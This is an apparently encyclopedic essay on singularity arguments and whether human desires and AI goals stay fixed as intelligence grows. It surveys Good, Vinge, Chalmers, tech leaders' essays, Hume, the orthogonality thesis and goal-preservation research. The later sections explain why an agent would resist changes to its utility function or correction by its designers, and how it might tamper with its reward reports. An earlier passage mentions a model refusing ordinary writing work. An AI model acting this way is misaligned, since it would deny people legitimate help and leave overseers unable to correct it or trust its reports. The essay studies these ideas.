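# Singularity models, fixed human goals and the origin of desire

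## How singularity models treat goals

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast and too strange for people to foresee or steer. In most accounts, it comes about through an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. The expected result is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to approach a "singularity" in human history. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, made superhuman intelligence central to the idea, and Ray Kurzweil's books later brought it to a wide public.

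Writers on the singularity discuss at length what the machines could do. But to call the outcome good or bad, they also need a view of what people will want by then and what the machines will be trying to achieve. In the founding texts, that view tends to appear in a proviso or an aside.

### Good's proviso

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

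Good's condition was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition concerns the machine's goals, because a machine can design its successors without caring about people, but people can stop inventing only if it invents on their behalf. Good had been more explicit a few years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture that IBM printed. He wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) then imagined a machine at the level of "the baby Newton" that learns its own construction and designs a larger, more economical successor. Such machines, "properly 'motivated'", could offer political and economic advice. He thought they would need to, because they would cause overpopulation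 by ending disease and unemployment by doing low-grade work efficiently.

In these passages, the machine's makers give it the goal of serving people. Good saw that the machines would change population and employment. He treated these changes as problems for the machines to solve, and did not ask whether people would still want the same things after them.

### Vinge's runaway

Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequences. He argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection does. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He listed several routes to this point, including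 computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

People's ordinary ambitions drive progress toward the singularity. Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first. The resulting machines would have purposes of their own and would no more be humankind's tools than humans are the tools of rabbits.

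Vinge also considered a friendlier arrangement, in which designers build rules of conduct into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. A person might then have a "willing slave" with a thousand times the person's capabilities, able to satisfy "every safe wish (whatever that means)". Vinge doubted that this would last, since rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals. He also noted in passing that one of his own wishes might be to become one of these godlike beings. This is a problem for the arrangement because granting that wish would change the person who made it, and perhaps the person's other wishes too.

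Vinge returned to this idea near the end of his paper, in a darker form. He wrote that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that kept growing would at some point look back at its earlier self. He asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with that self, and left the question open. The question concerns the goals of people who have themselves become superintelligent, a case that Good's remarks about docile machines do not cover.

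### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", meaning without disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention.

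Whether AI leads to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on how people first build it. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, so Chalmers expected a better version to follow soon.

The last step, which Chalmers calls the amplification premise, restates Good's argument as an induction. It covers only intelligence, not whether a system's wants grow with it. If every system can build a successor that is more intelligent by a fixed margin, say 10 percent, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. This works only if gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the crucial one. If a 10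 percent gain led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Its baseline model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Let *a* be the response of the pace of algorithmic improvement to the efficiency of existing algorithms, *b* its response to the capability of AI systems, and *c* the response of capability to efficiency. Progress speeds up without more human researchers or computing power only if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. In traditional industries, *a* alone is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution to AI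 research, *b* × *c*, has to make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model ability, now raises research productivity by about 9 percent. This is still below the threshold of 15 percent, though it has been rising. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a self-sustaining explosion in 49 percent of simulated cases. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and that its own AI accounted for some 80 percent of the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published later that month notes that people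 still set the research priorities.

These calculations hardly involve goals. In Tadepalli's model, only the developer has one, which is to get the most research done by dividing up researchers and computing power. Goals matter at several points in Chalmers's argument, although he ends his quotation from Good at "the last invention that man need ever make" and so leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile.

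Chalmers observes that people care about a singularity because they care about particular capacities, such as the capacity to do science, wage war or be happy. He therefore restates the argument with two variables. *G* is a capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming ability, and *H* is a capacity that people care about. *H* explodes along with *G* only if a large enough increase in *G* can always produce some increase in *H*. He finds this more plausible for science than for happiness, and suggests that design skill might instead correlate with the ability to create happy systems. People choose *H* by what matters to them now, and the formal argument has no step at which they could choose again.

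Goals also affect whether the intelligence explosion happens at all. People might decide to prevent it, and an AI+ might conclude that creating a more intelligent successor is against its own interests. Chalmers thought such failures of motivation were the most likely thing to stop the process.

Chalmers also considers how to make the result a good one. He proposes two ways of giving a machine human values, a term he uses to cover goals, desires and preferences. Designers could have it value the things that people value, such as peace, justice and scientific progress, or they could have it value the fulfilment of human values, whatever those are. Under the second method, a sufficiently powerful machine might fulfil people's values by changing them. Chalmers mentions this danger in a single sentence before turning to programming methods.

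### Desires, preferences and utility functions

To see what such a change would involve, suppose Maria, a smoker, wants a cigarette during a ten-minute break at work. Her want is a desire, a state that inclines her to bring something about. A preference is comparative. She would rather have a cigarette than chewing gum, and gum than nothing.

A utility function is a rule that assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Maria's might assign 10 to the cigarette, 4 to the gum and 0 to nothing. If she only has to choose among the three, only the order of the numbers matters. When the outcome is uncertain, the gaps between the numbers matter too. Here, she should turn down a guaranteed piece of gum, worth 4, for an even chance of a cigarette or nothing, worth 5 on average. Chalmers points out that a machine that follows decision theory needs a utility function, and that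 whoever sets the function in effect sets the machine's values.

Maria also wants to borrow a lighter. This is an instrumental goal, something she wants as a means to something else. Her final goal, which she wants for its own sake, is the calm that smoking brings. If the cigarettes stopped calming her, she would lose interest in the lighter too.

A smoker may want cigarettes and also wish that she did not want them. Her wish is a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who popularized the idea in a 1971 essay, thought it central to being a person, because a person can care about which of her desires lead to action, while other animals simply have desires. Chalmers uses the same idea when he calls human values imperfect on the ground that people desire some things that, on reflection, they would prefer not to desire.

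If a machine whose task is to satisfy Maria works from her ranking for this one break, it brings her a cigarette. If its designers add an outcome in which she no longer has the craving, she may rank that highest, and the machine offers a treatment. But suppose that gum is cheaper than either and that the machine can make her love gum. It does so, gum now scores 10, and the machine has done its job perfectly by its own measure. The treatment also changed her desires, but she wanted to lose the craving and never asked to love gum. A score that counts only satisfied first-order desires doesn't reflect this difference. Economists call preferences like her new one endogenous, meaning that the process meant to satisfy them has itself produced or altered them.

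### People's goals and the machine's goals

Maria changed while her machine kept the same goal. The machine could also have turned from her to something else while her craving stayed the same. What happens to people's goals is therefore a separate question from what goals the machine has.

The literature often fails to distinguish machine goals from human goals, partly because it uses "values" for both. Vinge is writing about the purposes of machines when he compares people to rabbits, and about those of people when he wonders how an enlarged mind would regard its former self, but he presents both as features of the same strange era. Chalmers devotes several pages to "constraining values", nearly all of them about the machine. The distinction matters because a guarantee that a machine will never abandon its goal doesn't show that human wants will stay the same, and evidence that human wants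 shift from decade to decade doesn't show that a machine's would.

The two questions overlap in one case, where the person becomes the machine. Chalmers expects a superintelligence that starts from an enhanced human brain, or from a computer emulation of one, to keep the basic values of its human source but to differ in less basic ones. For example, an emulation with an ordinary human wish to survive might come to value emulations more highly than biological people. Vinge would not commit himself on whether the basic values would survive many rounds of enhancement.

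### The fixed-desire assumption

The idea of the willing slave and much of the later optimism rest on the assumption that greater intelligence extends the preferences people have now. This fixed-desire assumption has three parts, and an author may hold any of them without the others.

The stability claim is that human wants stay roughly the same as the power to satisfy them grows. Many instrumental goals can still change, since nobody would want chemotherapy once a pill cured cancer, but the underlying wish for health has to last.

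The independence claim is that becoming more intelligent does not by itself change what an agent ultimately wants, whether the agent is a machine or an enhanced person. Chalmers traces the idea to David Hume and leans towards it without certainty. Nick Bostrom's similar orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, but it leaves open whether an agent's goals tend to change as its intelligence grows.

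The separateness claim is that wants exist before and apart from the system that satisfies them, so someone can identify them and give them to the system. This seems safe enough for wanting a cigarette on a break, but weaker for choices that people cannot understand. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers an AI that thinks in concepts beyond human reach but still wants to know what people think of its decisions. He compares it to someone asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would like dinner or the park first, but it can't usefully advise on the country. If people stood in that relation to a superintelligence, they would have no existing wants about the largest decisions for it to consult, and any preference they expressed would probably depend a good deal on how it had described the options.

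Authors rarely state all three claims, and the founding texts combine them in different ways. Chalmers leans towards independence, but he also warns that a machine could rewrite human values, which makes sense only if separateness and stability can both fail. Vinge's willing slave can grant wishes only if people already have them. He also worries that minds could outgrow themselves, which would undermine stability, at least for anyone who accepts enhancement. A follower of Kant who believes that greater reason brings better values would reject independence, but could still expect unenhanced people to go on wanting food, company and sleep.

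Goals can also be stable without being separate from the system that serves them. A music service that plays a listener only old favourites may itself keep the listener's taste from changing. Taken far enough, this becomes value lock-in, in which one set of values is permanently fixed. The opposite case is a child whose tastes in food change with age, no matter who cooks. A parent can keep up with those changes by asking again.

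Every version of the promise that a superintelligence will give people more of what they already want depends on stability and separateness. The promise depends on independence only when people raise their own intelligence, or when the machine serves them because of its own goals, without outside control.

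## The case that superintelligence gives people more of what they already want

What writers promise depends on how much they expect people themselves to change, and Ray Kurzweil expects the most change. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that people would merge with their technology until no distinction between human and machine remained. They would gain control of their bodies and live as long as they wanted, which he called "subtly different" from living forever. He expected only the drive to reach beyond current physical and mental limits to stay unmistakably human.

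Kurzweil still holds this view. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, places current AI models in a line that starts with the first hominid who picked up a stick to reach a higher branch. He predicts that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will connect people's brains to remote computers, and that by 2045 human intelligence will have grown a millionfold. People would be "smarter, funnier, sexier, more creative", which are all qualities they already admire.

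*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, interprets this as a world in which machines satisfy every human desire immediately. Kurzweil's own summary is more modest. He thinks that once people no longer have to compete for physical necessities, their main struggle will be for purpose and meaning. But the chapter also describes a wish of his that fits the promise well. His father died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and he hopes that an AI will combine them with DNA from the grave and people's memories to produce a convincing replica. He has had this wish since the years after the death and lacks only the means to fulfill it. He says the replica would be more like his father than his father would be had he lived, presumably because his father would have kept changing.

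Kurzweil relies on all three parts of the fixed-desire assumption. His argument depends most on independence, because it requires that someone whose intelligence has grown a millionfold still wants roughly what they wanted before. Separateness can hold only until the person who has the wishes merges with the technology. Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that the singularity would transform the concepts people use to give meaning to their lives. If those concepts change, people might no longer value being funny or sexy.

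### Smaller changes to people

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes mostly about changes in people's circumstances. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (unrelated to the chapter on Kurzweil with the same title) describes a future with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The results might include the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness, a lifespan of about 150 years and "biological freedom", meaning full control over one's weight, appearance and reproduction.

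People want most of these things now, so Amodei can easily rely on separateness. His version of stability is looser than Kurzweil's. He allows that hunter-gatherers might have thought a life without hunting meaningless, and he expects people to find new projects when AI does their work. But he thinks that basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy tend to lead people towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI would get them there sooner. On this view, opinions may change a great deal, as long as they move in the direction that present intuitions favour. Independence matters to Amodei mainly for the machines. He assumes that a properly aligned AI would not want to harm people, and he expects AI to keep getting smarter, so its goals have to last as it improves.

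One treatment Amodei considers would directly change what a person wants. He includes psychopathy among the conditions that AI might help with, perhaps by returning the adult brain to a more plastic state, though he is very unsure whether this is possible. A psychopath who gained empathy would begin to care about other people's pain, which he may never have wished to do. The treatment could be excellent for him and everyone around him without giving him more of what he already wanted.

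Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the most explicit about new wants. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he expects people in the 2030s still to love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He describes people as "hard-wired" to care about one another and not very interested in machines. But he writes that, if history is any guide, people will find "new things to do and new things to want". His example is the change in jobs after the industrial revolution. He suggests that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs and are playing games to entertain themselves.

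Altman therefore claims only that a core of wants is stable. He adds that expectations will rise as quickly as capabilities, which limits the promise more than he acknowledges. Suppose a woman has 10 of the 12 things she wants. If her means and her expectations both grow tenfold, she will have 100 of the 120 things she then wants. That is far more than she used to want, but it is the same share of her wants as before.

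Three months later, Altman (2025) predicted in *Abundant Intelligence* that almost everyone would want more AI working on their behalf, and that access to it might eventually count as a human right. Nobody could have had this specific want before the technology existed. But if people want AI only for what it does for them, the want is an instrumental goal, and the older wants it serves may not have changed.

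Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, relies most heavily on separateness. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which he signed in July 2025, promises everyone a system that knows them deeply, helps them achieve their goals and helps them grow into the person they aspire to be. The last promise covers second-order desires, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Zuckerberg said then that what people would direct superintelligence towards was an open question. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 2026, he answered that each person should decide. He now defines alignment as making sure an agent shares its user's goals and not the company's.

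Zuckerberg also writes in the later essay that people have "an infinite demand for new experiences". He can therefore accept much change in what people want, as long as each person's agent keeps up with it. He would let some systems improve themselves and pursue their own goals, but he does not count on independence to keep machines benevolent. He would keep people in control by making sure that people direct most of the world's computing power.

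### Means that serve almost any end

The best case for the promise allows for people's desires to change. Suppose Maria, the smoker from the earlier example, is 40 and cannot tell whether at 70 she will care most about her grandchildren, her garden or her prayers. Good health will help her with all three, while more land will help only with the garden. Health, free time and physical safety are useful for almost anything she might later want, so a machine can benefit her by providing them without first predicting how she will change.

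Most items on Amodei's medical list are such means, as is the time that Zuckerberg expects agents to free up by managing people's homes and finances. Meta also points out that two hundred years ago, 90 percent of people farmed to survive, and that technology has since freed people to spend more time on pursuits they choose. More food and shorter hours were worth having even though the farmers could not have listed those pursuits.

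Some final goals are also likely to last. Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships with other people, and Altman's examples of family and play are at least as old as farming. Natural selection takes many generations to change such inherited tendencies, and Amodei's forecast covers a decade. If nothing else changed these tendencies, people would almost certainly still love their children when the decade ended.

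But the technology can also change what people want. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years, drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would take only five to ten. Both assumed that people's appetites would stay the same. The GLP-1 drugs that Amodei credits with huge progress against obesity work largely by making people less hungry. Hunger is among the oldest and most deeply inherited wants, and a weekly injection can now reduce it. Many patients are glad of this because they wanted to lose weight more than they wanted to eat, but the treatment helps them by weakening one of their wants. The slow pace of evolution is a good reason to expect wants to stay stable in people who leave their biology alone, but for everyone else, stability depends on what they choose to alter.

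People can also use broadly useful means for very different ends. Thirty more healthy years would help someone who wants to take revenge as much as someone who wants to build a hospital. Maria may be glad at 40 to hear that she will live to 150, yet be horrified by what she would do with the last fifty years. The longer she lives, the less we can infer about her later goals from her approval at 40. Vinge's worry about a mind that outgrows its earlier self applies here even to people whose intelligence stays the same.

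There are a few goals that better technology does not serve. A monk who believes that accepting death is part of living well gains nothing from a longevity treatment, although he loses nothing if he is free to decline it. Amodei agrees that it would be wrong to force people to accept the benefits of AI, but he worries that those who refuse may be the people least able to make good decisions, and he suggests that AI might help to improve their understanding of science. A single conversation with a persuasive AI could easily change both what people believe and what they want. It might correct someone's mistaken belief that a vaccine doesn't work, but it would be changing the monk's desires if it persuaded him to hope for another century of life.

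### Taking people's wants as given

An optimist can answer that respecting people means starting from what they already want. Somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit, and if they disregard what people ask for, they will apply some other standard, usually their own. Zuckerberg complains in *The Future is for Everyone* that one leading model would not help someone write to a school's prospective parents, on the grounds that standardized tests are unethical. He argues that the history of democracy and economics has produced no single objective answer to what makes the best life, so people should decide for themselves.

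This is a strong objection to a machine that overrules its users. It is a weaker argument for taking wants as given, because whoever satisfies a want may also have helped create it. If producers create some of the demand they meet, as the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued, a company that defers to its customers may be deferring to wants that its own advertising created. The online magazine UnHerd notes that personalized advertising is Meta's main source of income.

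Altman calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI because their algorithms use people's short-term preferences to keep them scrolling, exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. Nobody forces people to scroll, and the feed does give them what they want in the short term.

Zuckerberg's test for alignment works poorly in this case. He argues that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use personal agents and scrutinize them, the companies will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But billions of people already use Meta's products, including its feeds. People may well scrutinize an agent that handles their finances more closely than they do a feed, and they may drop it sooner if it fails them. Even so, widespread use mainly shows that people want the agent when they use it, not whether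 it serves the wants they would stand by on reflection.

Altman would rather have AI pursue what people "collectively really want over the long-term". Zuckerberg denies that such a target exists, since people's values conflict and no technology can satisfy them all. Altman's version deals better with social media feeds, but someone still has to judge which wants are real, and deferring to people was supposed to avoid that.

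### Constant tastes and changing behaviour

A well-known argument in economics holds that people's tastes can stay stable even when their behaviour changes completely. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. When people start to behave differently, an economist should look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices.

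In Stigler and Becker's account, households value market goods only as inputs, which they combine with time and skill to produce the things they want for their own sake, called commodities. For Maria, a cigarette is an input and the calm it brings is the commodity. The hidden price of a commodity, its "shadow price", is the money and time needed to produce one more unit. It falls as a person gets better at producing the commodity.

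In Stigler and Becker's music example, the utility function *U*(*M*, *Z*) represents a person's tastes, where *M* is music appreciation and *Z* is everything else the person values. Music appreciation depends on the time spent on music and on a stock of skill, which they call consumption capital. Past listening and education add to this stock, but *U* stays the same as the stock grows.

Suppose an hour of listening to music gives Maria 1 unit of enjoyment at first and 3 units after ten hours of practice, while an hour of cards always gives her 2. She always values a unit from music and a unit from cards equally. At first, a unit takes 60 minutes of music or 30 minutes of cards, so she plays cards when she wants an enjoyable evening. After the practice, a unit takes only 20 minutes of music, so she listens to music instead. Her friends say she has acquired a taste for it, but Stigler and Becker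 would say she switched because she now needs less time to get the same enjoyment from music.

She might still practise because she can make up the early loss. In the first ten hours she gives up 10 units that cards would have provided, but each hour of listening after that gives her 1 unit more than cards would, so she breaks even after ten more hours. People with many years ahead of them have more time to make up the loss, so Stigler and Becker expect them to put more time into such skills. If so, a lifespan of 150 years could lead people to take up slower and more difficult pleasures even if their tastes stayed the same.

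Harmful addiction works the opposite way. Each dose of heroin reduces the user's later capacity to produce euphoria, so the shadow price of euphoria rises. If the user's demand for euphoria responds only weakly to its price, the user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria. The taste for euphoria stays constant here too.

An optimist could apply this to the new things Altman expects people to want. A job or game that nobody can now imagine might be a new way of producing amusement, company or status, which the subsistence farmer valued too. This would preserve much of the claim that human goals are stable, but it fits badly with Zuckerberg's defence of individual choice. If tastes barely differ between people, their disagreements come from differences in skill and circumstance. A central authority could then know a good deal about what everyone ultimately wants, and Zuckerberg says no one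 can know that.

Callahan's Mises Daily article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2001), which reuses Stigler and Becker's title, starts from the ordinary meaning of taste. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would say that their tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker know that people switch in this way, but Callahan thinks they have defined changes of taste out of existence by calling them changes in consumption capital.

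Data on real listeners do not easily settle this question. *Demand* (2011), a survey of research on the arts, reports Italian findings that people who actively take part in music listen to all kinds of it, while non-musicians mostly choose popular music. Consumption capital would explain this, since musicians have more skill. So would "learning by consuming", in which people discover through experience how much they like something. Or making music may have changed the musicians' tastes. All of these explanations predict roughly the same survey answers. Researchers can count someone's years of training, but they cannot directly observe how much enjoyment an hour of listening produces.

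Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they listed things it could not yet explain, such as why polygynous societies have become so rare. They wanted economists to judge it by its usefulness. It does lead to predictions, for example that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods less than the use of beneficially addictive ones. But these predictions also depend on assumptions about how skill builds up and how demand responds to price. If a prediction failed, an economist could revise those assumptions and still hold that tastes are constant. An economist who finds no hidden price behind a change in behaviour can always keep looking, so it is hard to say what would refute the thesis.

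Even if people's tastes were constant, their requests would still depend on the machine. Suppose a music service can introduce Maria to jazz or opera, and that ten hours of practice in either would raise her enjoyment of it to the same level. She will ask for more of whichever one the service plays her, because she will get more enjoyment from an hour of it than from an hour of the other. Her underlying taste is the same in both cases, as Stigler and Becker say, but if the service later uses her requests to infer what she wants, those requests will reflect its own earlier choice.

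## The case that greater intelligence leaves final goals unchanged

Stigler and Becker's music lover gets better at listening without becoming more intelligent, so her case does not bear on the independence claim that greater intelligence leaves final goals unchanged. Most support for that claim comes from philosophy and decision theory, starting with David Hume.

### Hume on reason and desire

Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason is the slave of the passions. A person can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what she wants, but she acts only if she also has a desire. If Maria, the smoker from the earlier examples, learns that cigarettes cause cancer, she has a motive to quit because she already wants to stay healthy. Someone who wanted to die young could learn the same fact and keep smoking.

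If Hume was right, a more intelligent agent will have truer beliefs and better plans, and therefore new instrumental goals, but reasoning alone will never give it a new final goal. His opponents think that some beliefs can motivate people without help from a desire. On their view, anyone who fully understood that cruelty is wrong would want to avoid it, and a superintelligence might reason its way to kindness, whatever its makers had intended. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, cites Hume's separation of belief and motive as one answer to this objection.

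Hume's theory covers only the changes that reasoning could bring about. An operation that doubled Maria's memory might weaken her affection for her sister as a side effect. She would have become more intelligent and lost a final goal, which is consistent with Hume's theory.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. One of these agents is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

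Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates how this differs from rationality with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, books all his dental work for Tuesdays.

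Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack the ability to understand them. Separating planning from moral understanding makes the thesis easier to defend, but we can conclude less from it about minds that people would call wise. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the singularity argument depends on a broader kind of intelligence than skill at planning, and Olle Häggström has replied to them.

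The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire might outweigh any belief that motivates by itself, or a very intelligent agent might never come to hold such beliefs. Designers might also build a system with nothing like human beliefs and desires, and direct it at any goal they chose.

Bostrom allows exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so it does not imply that programmers know how to give a machine the goal they want. Francis Heylighen, who thinks that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings, rejects the thesis altogether.

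Suppose a machine of moderate intelligence and a superintelligence both want to save trees. According to the orthogonality thesis, both could exist. But the first machine might improve itself until it was as intelligent as the second, and the thesis gives no reason to expect that it would still care about trees.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2007) gave such a reason in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that almost every advanced system would try to protect its utility function from modification. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

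Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. The argument does not apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will revise whenever it learns something useful.

Suppose an agent has the utility function *U* and could replace it with a new function, *V*. It should switch only if

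E[*U* | pursue *V*] > E[*U* | pursue *U*],

where E stands for the expected value. *U* appears on both sides because the agent has to decide with the function it has now. It makes no difference how highly *V* would rate the result.

For example, suppose *U* counts the trees an agent saves and *V* counts clean lakes. If the agent keeps *U* as its goal, it will save 100 trees. If it switches to *V*, it will work on lakes and save only the 10 trees that grow on their shores. It compares 100 trees with 10 and keeps *U*, even if switching would produce a thousand clean lakes.

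Now suppose that a rich lover of lakes promises to save 500 more trees if the agent switches. The total would be 510 trees, so the agent should accept. If it is unsure she will keep her word, it should accept as long as it puts the chance above 18 percent, since 10 + 0.18 × 500 = 100. After the switch, the agent will protect its new goal as carefully as it protected the old one, and will go back to trees only if that would be better for the lakes.

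In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out which agents follow this rule. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board.

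A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. It types the command because every later moment will then get the maximum score of 1. If each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10, the highest possible. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but does not realize that a new function would change how it plays, so it has no preference either way and might type the command by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but it foresees that it would play worse chess after the change, so it does not type the command.

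Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that chooses optimally at the start will never change itself in a way that makes its later choices worse by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. But Everitt and colleagues admit it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since they measure performance with the same function that these agents maximize.

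Real systems may not be realistic in this sense. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions: the agent must use a model of the world to judge future scenarios by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how a modification would affect its behaviour, and its utility function must not favour the modification. Some common machine learning methods do not meet them. Model-free reinforcement learning, for instance, fails the first, because the system learns which actions bring reward without predicting their consequences.

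Agents that do meet the conditions may cause other problems. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If its designers meant it to learn people's values gradually, it may prefer to stop learning and keep its first guess. To serve Maria as her tastes change, a machine would need a goal that can stay the same, such as "give Maria what she wants at the time". Even then, it might tamper with the information it receives. For example, the chess AI could leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program to report that it had won.

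*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a more basic objection, that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the same title simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, does not press the button, and stops. She worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time.

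The critic replies that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and chose something that would stop her from getting one. This seems right if she wants the wall to end up blue. It is less clear if she only cares about pursuing whatever goals she has at the time. The agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe have the first kind of goal, because their utility functions rank outcomes, including those that occur after the agent has changed. One of the paper's defenders in the discussion finds it plausible that people will build AIs like this, but notes that the argument then depends on how people build them, not just on rationality.

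### When an agent would change its goals

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

- **Social signalling.** Other agents may refuse to make a deal with an agent they cannot trust. It could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them inspect its code to check.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what the agent wants, as the lover of lakes does, and it may change its goals to please them or to frustrate them.
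- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may want to become compassionate, just as a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes.
- **Storage costs.** An agent may delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter.

Storing a rule takes up memory that an agent could use for something else. Suppose the tree-saving agent has a rule about trees on a remote island. The rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever mattering, and it would then save 100 trees, so it saves a tenth of a tree on average. If the agent could use the memory to save two trees elsewhere, it should delete the rule.

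In a footnote, Bostrom adds the case of agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because this would be a sign that the others had done so too, although it could get the same result by acting as if it had the goal.

In all these cases, the change is an improvement by the agent's old utility function, so the cases are consistent with the rule. But a more intelligent agent may encounter them more often. People cannot prove to each other that they have changed what they ultimately want. Software that could rewrite itself and show others the result might be able to prove this, and Bostrom suggests that such agents could use this ability to enforce deals. They might then change their final goals much more often than people do, even though greater intelligence alone would not have made them want anything new.

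### Goals that rest on a mistaken view of the world

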